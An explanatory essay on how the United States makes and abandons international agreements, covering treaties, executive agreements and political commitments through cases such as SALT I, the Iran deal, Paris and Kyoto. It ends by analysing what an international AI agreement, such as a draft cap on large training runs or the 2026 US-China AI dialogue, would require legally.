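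The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settled financial claims with foreign governments, but the courts have said little about how much further the power goes. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) explains that if the president's authority is unclear, a court may consider whether Congress approved, objected or stayed silent. Nixon used a sole executive agreement in 1973 to end American participation in the Vietnam War. The State Department based the 2025 investment fund with Ukraine on Article II alone, although it can usually cite a statute as well. Presidents sometimes draw their authority from an earlier treaty instead, such as a defence treaty that allows later agreements about American troops.

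Political commitments also need no vote. A government that abandons one does not break international law, and a president can carry one out only with powers he already has at home. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department justified every political commitment in its published reports up to October 2025 by citing the president's authority to represent the country abroad. The department must now send the significant ones to Congress, but not those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

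| Route | Source of authority | Vote needed | Binding in international law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Senate consent | Two thirds of senators voting | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A law | Majorities in both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | Yes |
| Sole executive agreement | The president's constitutional powers | None | Yes |
| Political commitment | The president's power to conduct diplomacy | None | No |

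The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has sometimes forbidden presidents to join an agreement unless the Senate approves it or a law authorises it. In 1961, for example, an arms control law barred the government from committing the United States to limit its armaments except by treaty or further legislation.

### SALT I: a missile freeze approved by both houses

That law applied when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences indefinitely, to the Senate. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for only five years, and Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve it by legislation.

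The House approved the SALT I Interim Agreement by 329 votes to 7 in August 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 to 2 in September, the same margin it had given the ABM Treaty. Both majorities were far above two thirds, so SALT I is not evidence that an arms agreement can pass as legislation when the Senate would reject it as a treaty. NAFTA is better evidence of that, but it was a trade agreement.

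Senators still used the law to influence the next negotiation. The freeze left the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, partly because the Americans had more bombers and could fit several warheads on one missile. Senator Henry Jackson added an amendment asking that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. SALT II later set the same ceilings for both countries.

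The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before SALT II was ready. Each government announced it would keep to the old limits while the talks continued, so a binding agreement became a political commitment without another vote.

### Iran: a deal that a minority could save

Obama's nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment from the start. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. It promised, for instance, to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years. American law allowed the president to waive the sanctions, so Obama could carry out his side of the deal without new legislation.

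In May 2015 Congress passed a law, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate, that gave it up to 60 days to review any nuclear deal with Iran before the president could waive the sanctions. Congress could stop him only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house, so 34 senators could save the deal, whereas the same number can defeat a treaty.

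Obama did not need his veto, because only 58 of the required 60 senators voted to end debate on the resolution on 10 September. The next day the House voted 269 to 162 against a motion to approve the deal. The deal took effect in January 2016, although majorities in both houses opposed it.

In Putnam's terms, Obama enlarged the American win-set by changing the approval rule, but he could not bind his successor. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump, who had never wanted the deal, withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, which was voluntary defection in Putnam's sense. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, and United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025.

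### Paris: keeping the targets non-binding

The 2015 Paris Agreement is legally binding, but the emission targets that countries set under it are not. This was partly because of the Senate. Sue Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer for nearly three decades, told the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw* (2026) podcast that the Obama administration did not want to bring home another Kyoto Protocol. When the Senate approved the original climate convention in 1992, Republicans wanted to be sure that its emissions goal was not binding. They also obtained some assurance, though not an ironclad one, that any later agreement with binding targets would come back to the Senate.

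Biniaz compares the climate agreements by whether their targets are binding, which countries have them and who decides what they are.

| Agreement | Binding targets? | Which countries? | Who sets the targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Yes | Industrialised countries | All governments, by negotiation |
| Copenhagen and Cancún, 2009–2010 | No | All | Each government |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No, but procedures are binding | All | Each government |

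Nothing agreed at Copenhagen or Cancún had legal force. Most governments wanted more, but the United States and China would not accept Kyoto's model. New Zealand's negotiators suggested the compromise used in Paris. A member must submit a target, update it and let others review its progress, but does not break the agreement if it misses the target.

One word in the final text nearly undid this distinction. On the last day in Paris, American officials noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, instead of the "should" they had expected. John Kerry, then secretary of state, warned that the United States could not accept the text with that wording. The secretariat changed the word in a list of technical corrections that it read aloud before governments adopted the agreement.

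Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without seeking approval from either house of Congress. Before the Paris conference, his officials had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they would treat the result as an executive agreement if the targets were not binding. In *The Paris Agreement*, a defence of the deal, Biniaz (2019) argues that the president's own powers, existing legislation and the 1992 climate convention gave him ample authority to join.

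Biniaz also argues that Paris satisfies the spirit of the Byrd-Hagel resolution, in which the Senate opposed any agreement that set binding limits without commitments from developing countries, or that seriously harmed the US economy. She writes that the resolution's conditions don't strictly apply, because the Paris targets are not binding. But Paris covers both developed and developing countries, and each government chooses a target to suit its own economy and may change it later. Chuck Hagel agreed, telling a House hearing in April 2019 that he supported Paris because it met the resolution's requirements.

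Robert Byrd had wanted firmer commitments from China, but the Paris Agreement does not legally require China to meet its target. The first American target was a cut of 26 to 28 percent by 2025, while China mainly promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. The agreement removes the unequal treatment that senators objected to in 1997, mostly because it does not legally require the United States to meet its target either.

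The Byrd-Hagel resolution applied to climate agreements after Kyoto as well, and the Paris Agreement met its conditions, but this gave Paris little protection. Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that neither the Trump administration nor the Senate seems to have considered the resolution when they debated whether to stay in the agreement.

### Leaving Paris, and leaving treaties the Senate approved

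The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Kyoto Protocol Can Tell Us About How Treaties Are Made* gives the usual objection to executive agreements, that they are easy to make and easy to tear up. The United States, for example, has now left the Paris Agreement twice.

Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but members cannot give notice until they have belonged for three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was a member again after 107 days. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the three years had already passed, so he could give notice immediately and wait only the final year.

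Presidents have also abandoned treaties that the Senate approved by large margins.

| Agreement | How the United States joined | Notice of withdrawal | Withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Senate, 88–2 | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Senate, 93–5 | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Paris Agreement | The president | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement (rejoined 2021) | The president | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
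| Climate convention | Senate, without opposition | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he wanted to build missile defences that it prohibited. Neither he nor Trump, who left the INF Treaty, asked the Senate to approve his withdrawal.

The last withdrawal in the table is from the 1992 climate convention, which the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, no other country has announced that it would leave. The exit date, taken from the United Nations' notice *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026), had not arrived by December 2026, so the United States was still formally a member of the convention, though no longer of the Paris Agreement.

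The law on leaving a treaty is fairly permissive. Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith write in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that, under the mainstream view, a president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress restricts it. The Supreme Court has never settled the matter. Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, but in 1979 the justices declined to decide whether he had the power to do so.

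Congress has occasionally tried to make leaving a treaty harder. A 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested it, and an earlier restriction did not work well. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph one another's territory from the air. The following May, Trump's officials notified the other members of the withdrawal without waiting the 120 days.

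Senate approval may still have kept the United States in the climate convention for longer. Biniaz understands that some officials in Trump's first administration wanted to leave both Paris and the convention, while others wanted to stay in Paris with a weaker target. They compromised by leaving only Paris.

Senate approval may also make it easier for a later president to rejoin an agreement. Only members of the climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, and Biniaz has heard that some officials wanted to leave the convention to prevent another president from rejoining Paris as quickly as Biden did. She and Galbraith think the Senate's 1992 consent to the convention remains valid unless the Senate repeals it, so a future president could rejoin the convention without a new vote. Biniaz got the idea from two statutes that let presidents join the International Labour Organization and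 UNESCO. In each case, one president used the law to join and, after the United States had left, a different president used the same law to rejoin. A Senate resolution is not a statute, so a court may not accept the comparison. If it doesn't, a president could ask for a new Senate vote, ask both houses for a law, or try to rejoin on presidential authority alone.

Rejoining would take 90 days for the convention and 30 more for Paris. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, predicted at a climate conference in November 2026 that the United States would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to resume a broader leading role.

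### Do treaties last longer on average?

Famous withdrawals are poor evidence about ordinary agreements. Nyarko's 2019 article *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared treaties with congressional-executive agreements, using 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012.

The article uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after treatment. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long. The same is true of agreements still in force. Nyarko tracked whether each agreement remained in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list, and estimated the chance that it would drop off the list in a given year. The comparison adjusts for other differences between agreements, such as which president was in office.

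Treaties lasted longer than comparable congressional-executive agreements. Small differences in the share that end each year can add up. In a hypothetical example, if 2 percent of treaties and 4 percent of congressional-executive agreements ended each year, about 67 percent of the treaties would remain after 20 years, compared with 44 percent of the congressional-executive agreements.

Nyarko likens a treaty to a "pinky promise", a way for a government to show that it is serious. On this reading, a president has to use time and favours to seek 67 votes, so other governments can infer that he would not do so for an agreement he expected to abandon. The legal form may then mostly signal commitment that already existed. The same pattern would appear if presidents chose the treaty route for agreements they expected to last, and adjusting for the president in office does not rule out that explanation.

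How long an agreement stays in force is also an imperfect measure of how well it holds up. In a comment on Nyarko's article, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos calls it a proxy for durability. An agreement may end because it did its job or because a better one replaced it, and governments can ignore one that is still in force. SALT I would count as short-lived, although both sides kept to its limits after it expired.

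Hathaway (2008), reasoning from the law, reached a different conclusion in *Treaties' End*. She argued that agreements approved by both houses make more reliable commitments, because the law that approves them usually also puts them into effect at home, and a president cannot repeal a law alone. Nyarko's data count against this as a general rule, but they cannot show what would happen to a particular agreement under the other procedure. They also leave out political commitments, such as the Iran deal, because *Treaties in Force* does not list them.

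### What a president gives up by avoiding the vote

A president acting alone can promise only what existing law and presidential powers allow. Before the Copenhagen conference in 2009, the House had passed a climate bill but the Senate had not. Obama's negotiators therefore offered an emissions cut "in the range of 17%", in line with the legislation they expected. The Senate never passed it, and the administration had to rely on older laws such as the Clean Air Act.

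How much an agreement requires is separate from whether it is legally binding, though. Iran accepted detailed limits under a nonbinding deal, while the binding parts of the Paris Agreement require little more than paperwork. The Iran deal's weakness was that the American side depended on the president continuing to sign waivers.

Biniaz defends the Paris bargain by arguing that the European Union would have accepted negotiated, binding targets but the United States and China would not. She also credits Paris with lowering expected warming from nearly 4 degrees. That is generous, because some of the fall would probably have happened anyway as solar power and batteries became cheaper. Her argument about participation is stronger, since the United States never ratified Kyoto, which set binding targets.

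The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, which required deep emissions cuts. The Paris Agreement required less and was easy to join, but it also proved easy to leave. Nyarko's averages suggest that Senate approval can make an agreement somewhat more durable, but the withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties show that it does little to stop a president determined to leave. A president who lacks 67 votes in the Senate cannot get a treaty approved, so he must choose between an agreement that may last only until the next election and no agreement at all.

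### Objections to going round the Senate

Some scholars think the Constitution forbids much of this, because it provides only one procedure for making treaties and a two-thirds rule would mean little if presidents could ignore it whenever they lacked the votes. Mulligan cites Laurence Tribe, who argued in 1995 that Congress can approve significant international agreements only through the treaty clause. John Yoo accepted congressional-executive agreements on subjects where Congress has constitutional power to legislate, such as trade, but thought arms control and military alliances required treaties.

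Defenders reply that the Constitution's rules for the states distinguish a "treaty" from an "agreement or compact", which suggests that not every international agreement is a treaty in the constitutional sense. They can also point to practice going back to 1792, when Congress first authorised postal agreements. No court has ruled that the two procedures are fully interchangeable or said which agreements must go to the Senate. Congress and presidents have largely settled this between themselves. As a precedent, SALT I fits poorly with Yoo's view of arms control.

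Whether the president had authority to join the Paris Agreement is a harder question, because no single statute or treaty expressly gave it. Some scholars say express authorisation is unnecessary if the president can already carry out the agreement under existing law and Congress has not objected. Critics answer that the power to do something at home does not include the power to promise it to foreign governments. Biniaz notes that the Senate never said Paris needed its consent, and that 22 senators who urged Trump to leave did not raise the issue. Senators had been told of the plan in advance, so their silence carries some weight, but it is a weak basis for a commitment that other countries expect to last decades.

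Another objection is that these agreements can be undemocratic. Treaties require broad agreement across parties, while a president can make sole executive agreements and political commitments that most of Congress opposes, as Obama did with Iran. But the two-thirds rule is not especially democratic either, because the 34 senators who can defeat a treaty could come from 17 states with less than 8 percent of the country's population, and the House, whose seats follow population, has no vote.

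Approval by both houses addresses both complaints, and Hathaway wanted it to replace the treaty procedure for nearly all agreements. It would help less with the agreements that most divide the parties, because those agreements would still need 60 votes in the Senate, the requirement that stopped Obama's climate bill.

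## Is ratification the cause of failure, or a sign of missing interest?

The usual explanation for a treaty lost at home is that the government wanted the agreement and other countries would have kept it, but somebody with a veto at home refused. Each part of this can be wrong. A president may sign a treaty he doesn't want and let the legislature take the blame. Senators who expect foreign governments to cheat, or to gain more from the deal than their own country does, may be rejecting a treaty that a more careful president would also have rejected. A very expensive treaty may fail under any ratification procedure, because its costs turn businesses, unions and voters against it. And a government may stay out of a climate treaty because it will benefit from other countries' emissions cuts anyway.

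These explanations are hard to separate from the veto, because an oil company's losses or a general distrust of arms control can defeat a treaty only by influencing senators. So it helps to ask more narrowly whether a different approval procedure would have produced a different result with the same costs, opinions and foreign terms.

The United States would have ratified the test ban treaty if its president could ratify alone, as Canada's prime minister can. Clinton wanted to ratify, and the country had already stopped testing. Many senators feared cheating, but Clinton had access to the same intelligence and came to the opposite conclusion. Their fear mattered because the treaty needed the Senate's consent. The two-thirds rule made no difference, since the treaty got 48 votes for and 51 against and would also have failed by simple majority.

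The US Senate's refusal to approve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not the only reason the treaty is not in force. Seven other countries whose ratification is required have never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Several of these eight governments have no independent legislature that could block ratification.

### Governments that could ratify the test ban and haven't

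China signed the test ban in September 1996, two months after its last announced nuclear test. It had bargained hard over the text and won a late concession requiring 30 of the 51 council members to approve an inspection. The government says it supports the treaty and that the National People's Congress has been considering it since about 2000. The Communist Party controls the Congress, so the treaty has stayed there for a quarter of a century because the leadership is content to leave it. The same legislature approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, less than five months after China signed it, and Xi Jinping handed over the ratification that day.

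Outside analysts usually assume that China is waiting for the United States to ratify the test ban treaty. Ratifying first would mean giving up a legal freedom that Washington kept. China may also want to be able to test again. Its arsenal is growing quickly, and it has less data for designing new warheads because it has carried out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. If China is only waiting, it should ratify soon after the United States does, but if it values the option to test, it will find another reason to delay. Nobody can tell which explanation is right while the United States stays out, though Britain, France and Russia all ratified without waiting for the Senate.

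Israel has also signed without ratifying. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi 2016) lists it among the countries where the government can ratify a treaty without the legislature. India's cabinet can also ratify without the legislature, and India has never signed. In both countries, the government's view of its security explains the missing ratification better than any domestic vote does.

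China's case therefore shows that a treaty can stall without a domestic veto. The Senate's veto in 1999 may still have mattered, and if Beijing really is waiting for Washington, the Senate is part of the reason China has not ratified.

### What Kyoto would have cost six governments

Cost is a more serious rival explanation for the Kyoto Protocol than for the test ban. Harrison and Sundstrom compared six parties with emission targets: the United States, Australia, Japan, Russia, Canada and the European Union. The effort required of each is better measured by the gap between its target and the emissions it expected in 2010 without new policies than by the official target alone, because some countries' emissions had already fallen since 1990 while others' were rising fast.

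| Party | Target, compared with 1990 | Cut below expected 2010 emissions | Who had to agree | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0% | None | The president, in practice | 2004 |
| EU (15 members) | −8% | 3–9% | Every member's parliament and EU bodies | 2002 |
| Japan | −6% | 12% | Parliament | 2002 |
| Canada | −6% | 29% | The prime minister, in practice | 2002 |
| Australia | +8% | 14–29% | The cabinet | Refused in 2002, ratified in 2007 |
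| United States | −7% | 31% | The president and two thirds of the Senate | No |

The size of the emissions cut predicts every decision made by 2004 except Canada's, and does so much better than the number of bodies that could veto ratification. The EU needed the approval of 15 national parliaments as well as its own institutions, and none refused. Its target was comparatively cheap to meet because Germany had closed inefficient factories in the former East and Britain was switching from coal to gas. Those two countries' cuts exceeded the whole EU's commitment.

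Australia stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol because John Howard's government chose not to ratify it, citing the cost and the danger to Australian industry. The cabinet could have ratified it without parliament's approval. Kevin Rudd ratified the protocol in December 2007, on the day he became prime minister.

The United States also had reason to worry about other countries' gains. Stuart Eizenstat, who led its delegation in Kyoto, told Harrison and Sundstrom that the team had cared about how the American cut compared with Europe's and Japan's, as well as its absolute size. A target of 7 percent, between Japan's 6 and Europe's 8, seemed to guard against criticism that American companies were at a disadvantage. But the United States had accepted a far larger cut than either when measured against expected emissions, and its competitors in China had no target.

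Free-riding explains less, because countries with the same temptation to leave emissions cuts to others acted differently. Japan and Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol after the United States had pulled out, even though staying in then looked worse for their own industries.

Voters may explain part of the difference. In a 2003 survey, 31 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Canadians called global warming a very serious problem, while the share in Britain, France, Germany and Italy ranged from 46 to 63 percent. Many European countries also use proportional representation, which helps Green parties win seats, so a committed minority of voters had more influence there. Japan had introduced some proportional seats in 1994, and its politicians also found it hard to reject a treaty named after a Japanese city.

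Canada provides the best evidence that procedure mattered. Its expected cut was almost as large as the American one, its economy was closely tied to the United States, and business and many provinces opposed ratification just as strongly. Jean Chrétien could overrule them, whereas Clinton could not ratify without the Senate. The comparison is imperfect because Chrétien was about to retire and cared less about the next election, and because the American president himself opposed the protocol by the time Canada ratified.

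Canada's experience after ratifying Kyoto weakens the idea that the Senate prevented large American cuts. The provinces could not stop ratification, but they owned the natural resources and could obstruct the policies needed to carry it out. By 2004 Canadian emissions were about a quarter above the 1990 level, and in 2011 the government gave notice that it would leave the protocol. The US Congress had been attaching conditions to bills since the 1990s to stop officials from implementing Kyoto without ratification. If Clinton had been able to ratify Kyoto without the Senate, the United States, like Canada, might well have failed to cut its emissions and then left the protocol.

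A treaty can also face little opposition and still lack committed supporters. *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, a 2025 law review article, argues that treaties approved with hardly any domestic conflict are the most vulnerable to later withdrawal, because no interest group has fought for them or is ready to defend them. Its examples are investment treaties and the statute of the International Criminal Court. Easy ratification can therefore be a poor sign of how much a country wants an agreement.

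### Did domestic politics shape the Kyoto bargain?

Putnam's theory implies that governments with more trouble at home should have won easier targets at Kyoto, and that easier targets should have made ratification quicker. McLean and Stone tested both predictions statistically.

They first estimated what each country would emit in 2010 without the protocol and subtracted that from its target to see whether it would have spare allowances to sell or need to cut emissions. They then modelled how likely each country was to ratify in a given month between 1997 and 2003, allowing for its target, wealth, population, political system and relationship with the EU. They also used information available in 1997 to predict how long ratification would take in 133 countries, and checked whether the countries predicted to take longer had won easier targets.

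They found no sign of either effect. Countries with easier targets did not ratify detectably faster, and countries likely to face delays did not get detectably easier targets. Belonging to the EU or applying to join mattered far more. Among countries with targets that had not yet ratified, EU members were about 36 times as likely to ratify in any month as comparable countries outside the EU, and applicants were about 22 times as likely. These ratios are very rough because only about three dozen countries had targets, but members and applicants clearly ratified faster.

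Poland's independent and quarrelsome parliament might have been a serious obstacle, but it wanted EU membership, and applicants had to adopt the EU's environmental laws and join its environmental treaties. Poland ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002. The European Commission later made it cut its planned emission allowances for 2005 to 2007 by 16.5 percent, and the government accepted the cut. Outside incentives gave parliament little reason to use its veto.

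McLean and Stone conclude that ratification constraints did not affect the bargaining, but they found that ratification itself varied with domestic politics. Among countries with targets, parliamentary systems ratified about eight times as fast as presidential ones, and right-wing governments were slower. Governments facing an opposition majority in the lower house, as Clinton's did, hardly ratified at all. McLean and Stone call domestic politics decisive in the American case, because the United States was powerful enough to resist European pressure.

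The study's test of the bargaining is also weaker than it appears. Of the 133 countries in it, 98 had no Kyoto target, so they all scored zero however difficult ratification was likely to be at home. Most of the rest were EU members or applicants. The study is good evidence that Putnam's theory explains little about Kyoto among those members and applicants, but much weaker evidence about countries such as Japan, which held back and won concessions.

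### How much do approval rules slow treaties down?

A single treaty gives researchers too few countries to compare, so the better statistical evidence comes from bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Countries have signed thousands of these on broadly similar terms, but the outcomes vary widely. By the end of 2005, Hungary had brought 56 of its 58 into force, while Brazil had signed 14 and ratified none.

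Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied how long such treaties took to enter into force after signature. Their data cover 2,595 treaties from 1959 to 2007 (Haftel and Thompson, *Codebook*, 2013). They scored the formal hurdles in each country by how many chambers had to approve a treaty and by what majority. They scored broader political constraints separately, by how many bodies could block government policy and whether other parties controlled those bodies.

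Formal hurdles had the larger effect. A country that scored one standard deviation above the average on formal hurdles brought treaties into force at a rate more than 25 percent lower. The model predicts that almost all treaties take effect within five years where the legislature has little or no role, but only about half do where both chambers must approve by a majority.

For broader political constraints, the same step above the average lowered the rate by about 8 percent. Haftel and Thompson also predict that about half of treaties take effect within five years when these constraints are fairly weak, and about a quarter when they are fairly strong. That gap looks too wide for an 8 percent effect, unless the effect changes over time, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

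Sometimes the obstacle was in the other country's legislature. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it quickly, but it stalled in the Russian parliament, where the oil lobby opposed opening the industry to foreigners. Boris Yeltsin was president then, and the Duma still acted independently.

Environmental treaties show a similar pattern. Spilker and Koubi followed 220 of them between 1950 and 2000, checking each year which of some 160 countries had ratified. Countries that required a supermajority in the legislature were less likely to ratify. Countries in general were also less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, meaning those with precise obligations, monitoring or enforcement, and a way to settle disputes. Approval rules and the treaty's burden therefore both matter.

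Kelley and Pevehouse offer another explanation for American delays. Approving a treaty takes legislative time and political capital that the president and senators could use for something else. A treaty may wait for years even if fewer than 34 senators oppose it, because nobody who controls the schedule wants it enough. Their statistical analysis supports this idea. This explanation falls between a veto and a lack of interest, since the president may sincerely favour the treaty but always want something else more.

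### Deals never signed, and refusals that suit a leader

Studies of signed treaties miss the agreements that leaders never signed because they expected to lose at home. This can make a strict legislature look harmless. Suppose that each of two countries could negotiate 100 agreements. The first country's legislature would reject 40 of them, but its leader foresees 36 of those rejections and doesn't sign those agreements. Only 4 of the 64 signed agreements fail, or about 6 percent. The second country's legislature would reject just 10, but its leader foresees none of the rejections and signs all 100 agreements, so 10 percent fail. The second legislature looks like the bigger obstacle, although the first has prevented four times as many agreements.

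A study that begins at signature can miss many failed negotiations. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations*, found that a third of the investment treaty negotiations begun by the United States and Canada failed, as did half of their negotiations over preferential trade agreements. Talks fail for many reasons, so these figures do not show how many deals legislatures blocked in advance.

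Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, studied an earlier stage by asking which pairs of countries formed trade agreements between 1950 and 1999. They used a score for veto players that rises when different parties control the branches of government. If one country moved from the average score to the highest in the data, the chance of an agreement in a given year fell by more than half. If both did, it fell by more than three quarters. The effect is large, but the change is extreme and the starting chance is low, since under 1 percent of pairs formed an agreement in a typical year. Still, the result suggests that veto players have much of their effect before there is anything to ratify.

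The opposite error is to blame a legislature's refusal when the leader was happy to lose. Haftel and Thompson point out that a government may sign a multilateral treaty expecting another country to block it, and so get credit for signing without being bound. Leaders can also sign to influence a debate at home. A former Brazilian diplomat told Haftel and Thompson that this was an important motive for Brazil's 14 unratified treaties, which the government hoped would make the domestic debate friendlier to foreign investors. Some of Clinton's former officials thought he had signed Kyoto with no plan to get it through the Senate. China's explanation for its delay in ratifying the test ban treaty is an extreme case, because the government attributes the delay to a legislature that its own party controls.

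Overlooking unsigned deals understates the importance of domestic vetoes, and taking every leader's excuse at face value overstates it. No study yet measures both errors well enough to show which is larger.

### When a different procedure would have changed the result

For individual American treaties, the vote counts and the president's position give a rough answer.

| Treaty | If a simple majority of the Senate had been enough | If the president could have ratified alone |
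|---|---|---|
| Versailles with reservations, 1920 | Senate approval, 49–35, but Wilson might have refused to ratify | No ratification on those terms |
| Test ban, 1999 | Defeat, 48–51 | Ratification |
| Disability convention, 2012 | Approval, 61–38 | Ratification |
| Kyoto under Clinton | Almost certain defeat | Possible ratification, but doubtful compliance |
| Kyoto under George W. Bush | Almost certain defeat | No ratification |

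The disability convention is the clearest case of a treaty failing solely because of the two-thirds rule, since the president and most senators wanted it. The test ban is a strong case of a legislature's veto keeping a willing government out of a treaty. The United States already did most of what both treaties required, so the material burden of complying cannot explain the refusal.

Ideological differences between the parties partly explain why the United States avoids some treaties, but they decide a treaty's fate only where the opposing party has enough votes to block it. They are a better explanation than American culture or superpower status. Bower rejects both of those because neither changed between the approval of the chemical weapons treaty and the defeat of the test ban.

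Kyoto is a weaker case for blaming the approval procedure. The Senate's opposition largely reflected the protocol's cost and the lack of targets for developing countries, and both chambers of Congress would have had a say over the policies needed to comply. After President Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the Senate's veto was no longer needed to keep the United States out.

Still, there were options besides accepting Kyoto's terms or having no agreement. Tamura (2005), in *Climate Change and the Credibility of International Commitments*, describes how foreign governments doubt that a country will carry out whatever its president signs when the president and legislature would both gain from some agreement but disagree about its terms. He argues that Clinton made this worse by seeking a deal abroad before there was a consensus at home, and that involving Congress earlier can make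 American promises more believable. Seeking a deal abroad first had worked for Carter on oil prices in 1978, but he had a willing faction at home and could lift the price controls himself. Clinton needed 67 senators, and 95 had already voted against the kind of treaty he brought back.

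## Who would have to approve an international AI agreement

An international agreement on AI could range from a telephone line between two capitals to a worldwide ban on building more capable systems. A US president can set up a telephone line alone, but a ban would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a law passed by both houses, and the government would also have to make American companies obey it. The agreements governments had reached by December 2026 were much closer to the telephone line than to the ban.

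### What a ban on large training runs would require

Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, have drafted a full treaty. Under it, governments would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many, so no company could train a new model on that scale. A lower limit of 10^23 would apply to post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

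Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission from a new international agency. A government would have to report each run before it started, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that deadline as often as it liked, subject to appeal. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also provides for monitoring large clusters of AI chips, inspecting suspected sites and restricting some kinds of research.

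The agency's technical staff could change the limits later, so a senator who accepted 10^24 might also be accepting a lower limit in the future. Members of the Montreal Protocol can also tighten its limits without going back to their legislatures, but member governments vote on those changes.

Most of this would need new American law, because a treaty cannot by itself make something a crime in American courts, and only Congress can provide money.

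| Part of the draft treaty | Existing American powers | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above the limit | No federal cap on private training | A law with penalties |
| Approval of smaller runs | A voluntary testing scheme | A law forcing companies to disclose code and data |
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | No general right of entry | A law, with warrants where an owner refuses |
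| Limits on research | Very little | A law that survives a free-speech challenge |
| Limits on military AI | The president commands the armed forces | Consent from Congress or the Senate, if the limits count as arms control |
| Controls on chip exports | Broad powers, already in use | Probably nothing |
| The agency's budget | None | Money from Congress |

The research limits would probably be challenged in court. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Inspections look easier, because Congress has already written rules for foreign inspectors in chemical plants.

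Timing would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement than it was for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress took 18 months after the Senate's vote to pass the law implementing the convention, and little happened in the meantime because hardly any American company wanted to make nerve gas. Because several companies do want to train larger AI models, if a president ratified a ban on large training runs before Congress passed the law implementing it, the first company to start one could put the United States in breach.

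### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China held talks devoted entirely to AI in September 2026. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them in advance as the first of their kind since Donald Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. The two teams met during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so officials who usually negotiate tariffs were also handling AI.

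Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

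China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the AI dialogue and the channel as item seven in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The list matches the American account in substance, except that the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

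Both accounts describe a political commitment. Neither mentions a signed agreement or ratification, and neither creates a legal duty to report anything. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet doesn't define "incident".

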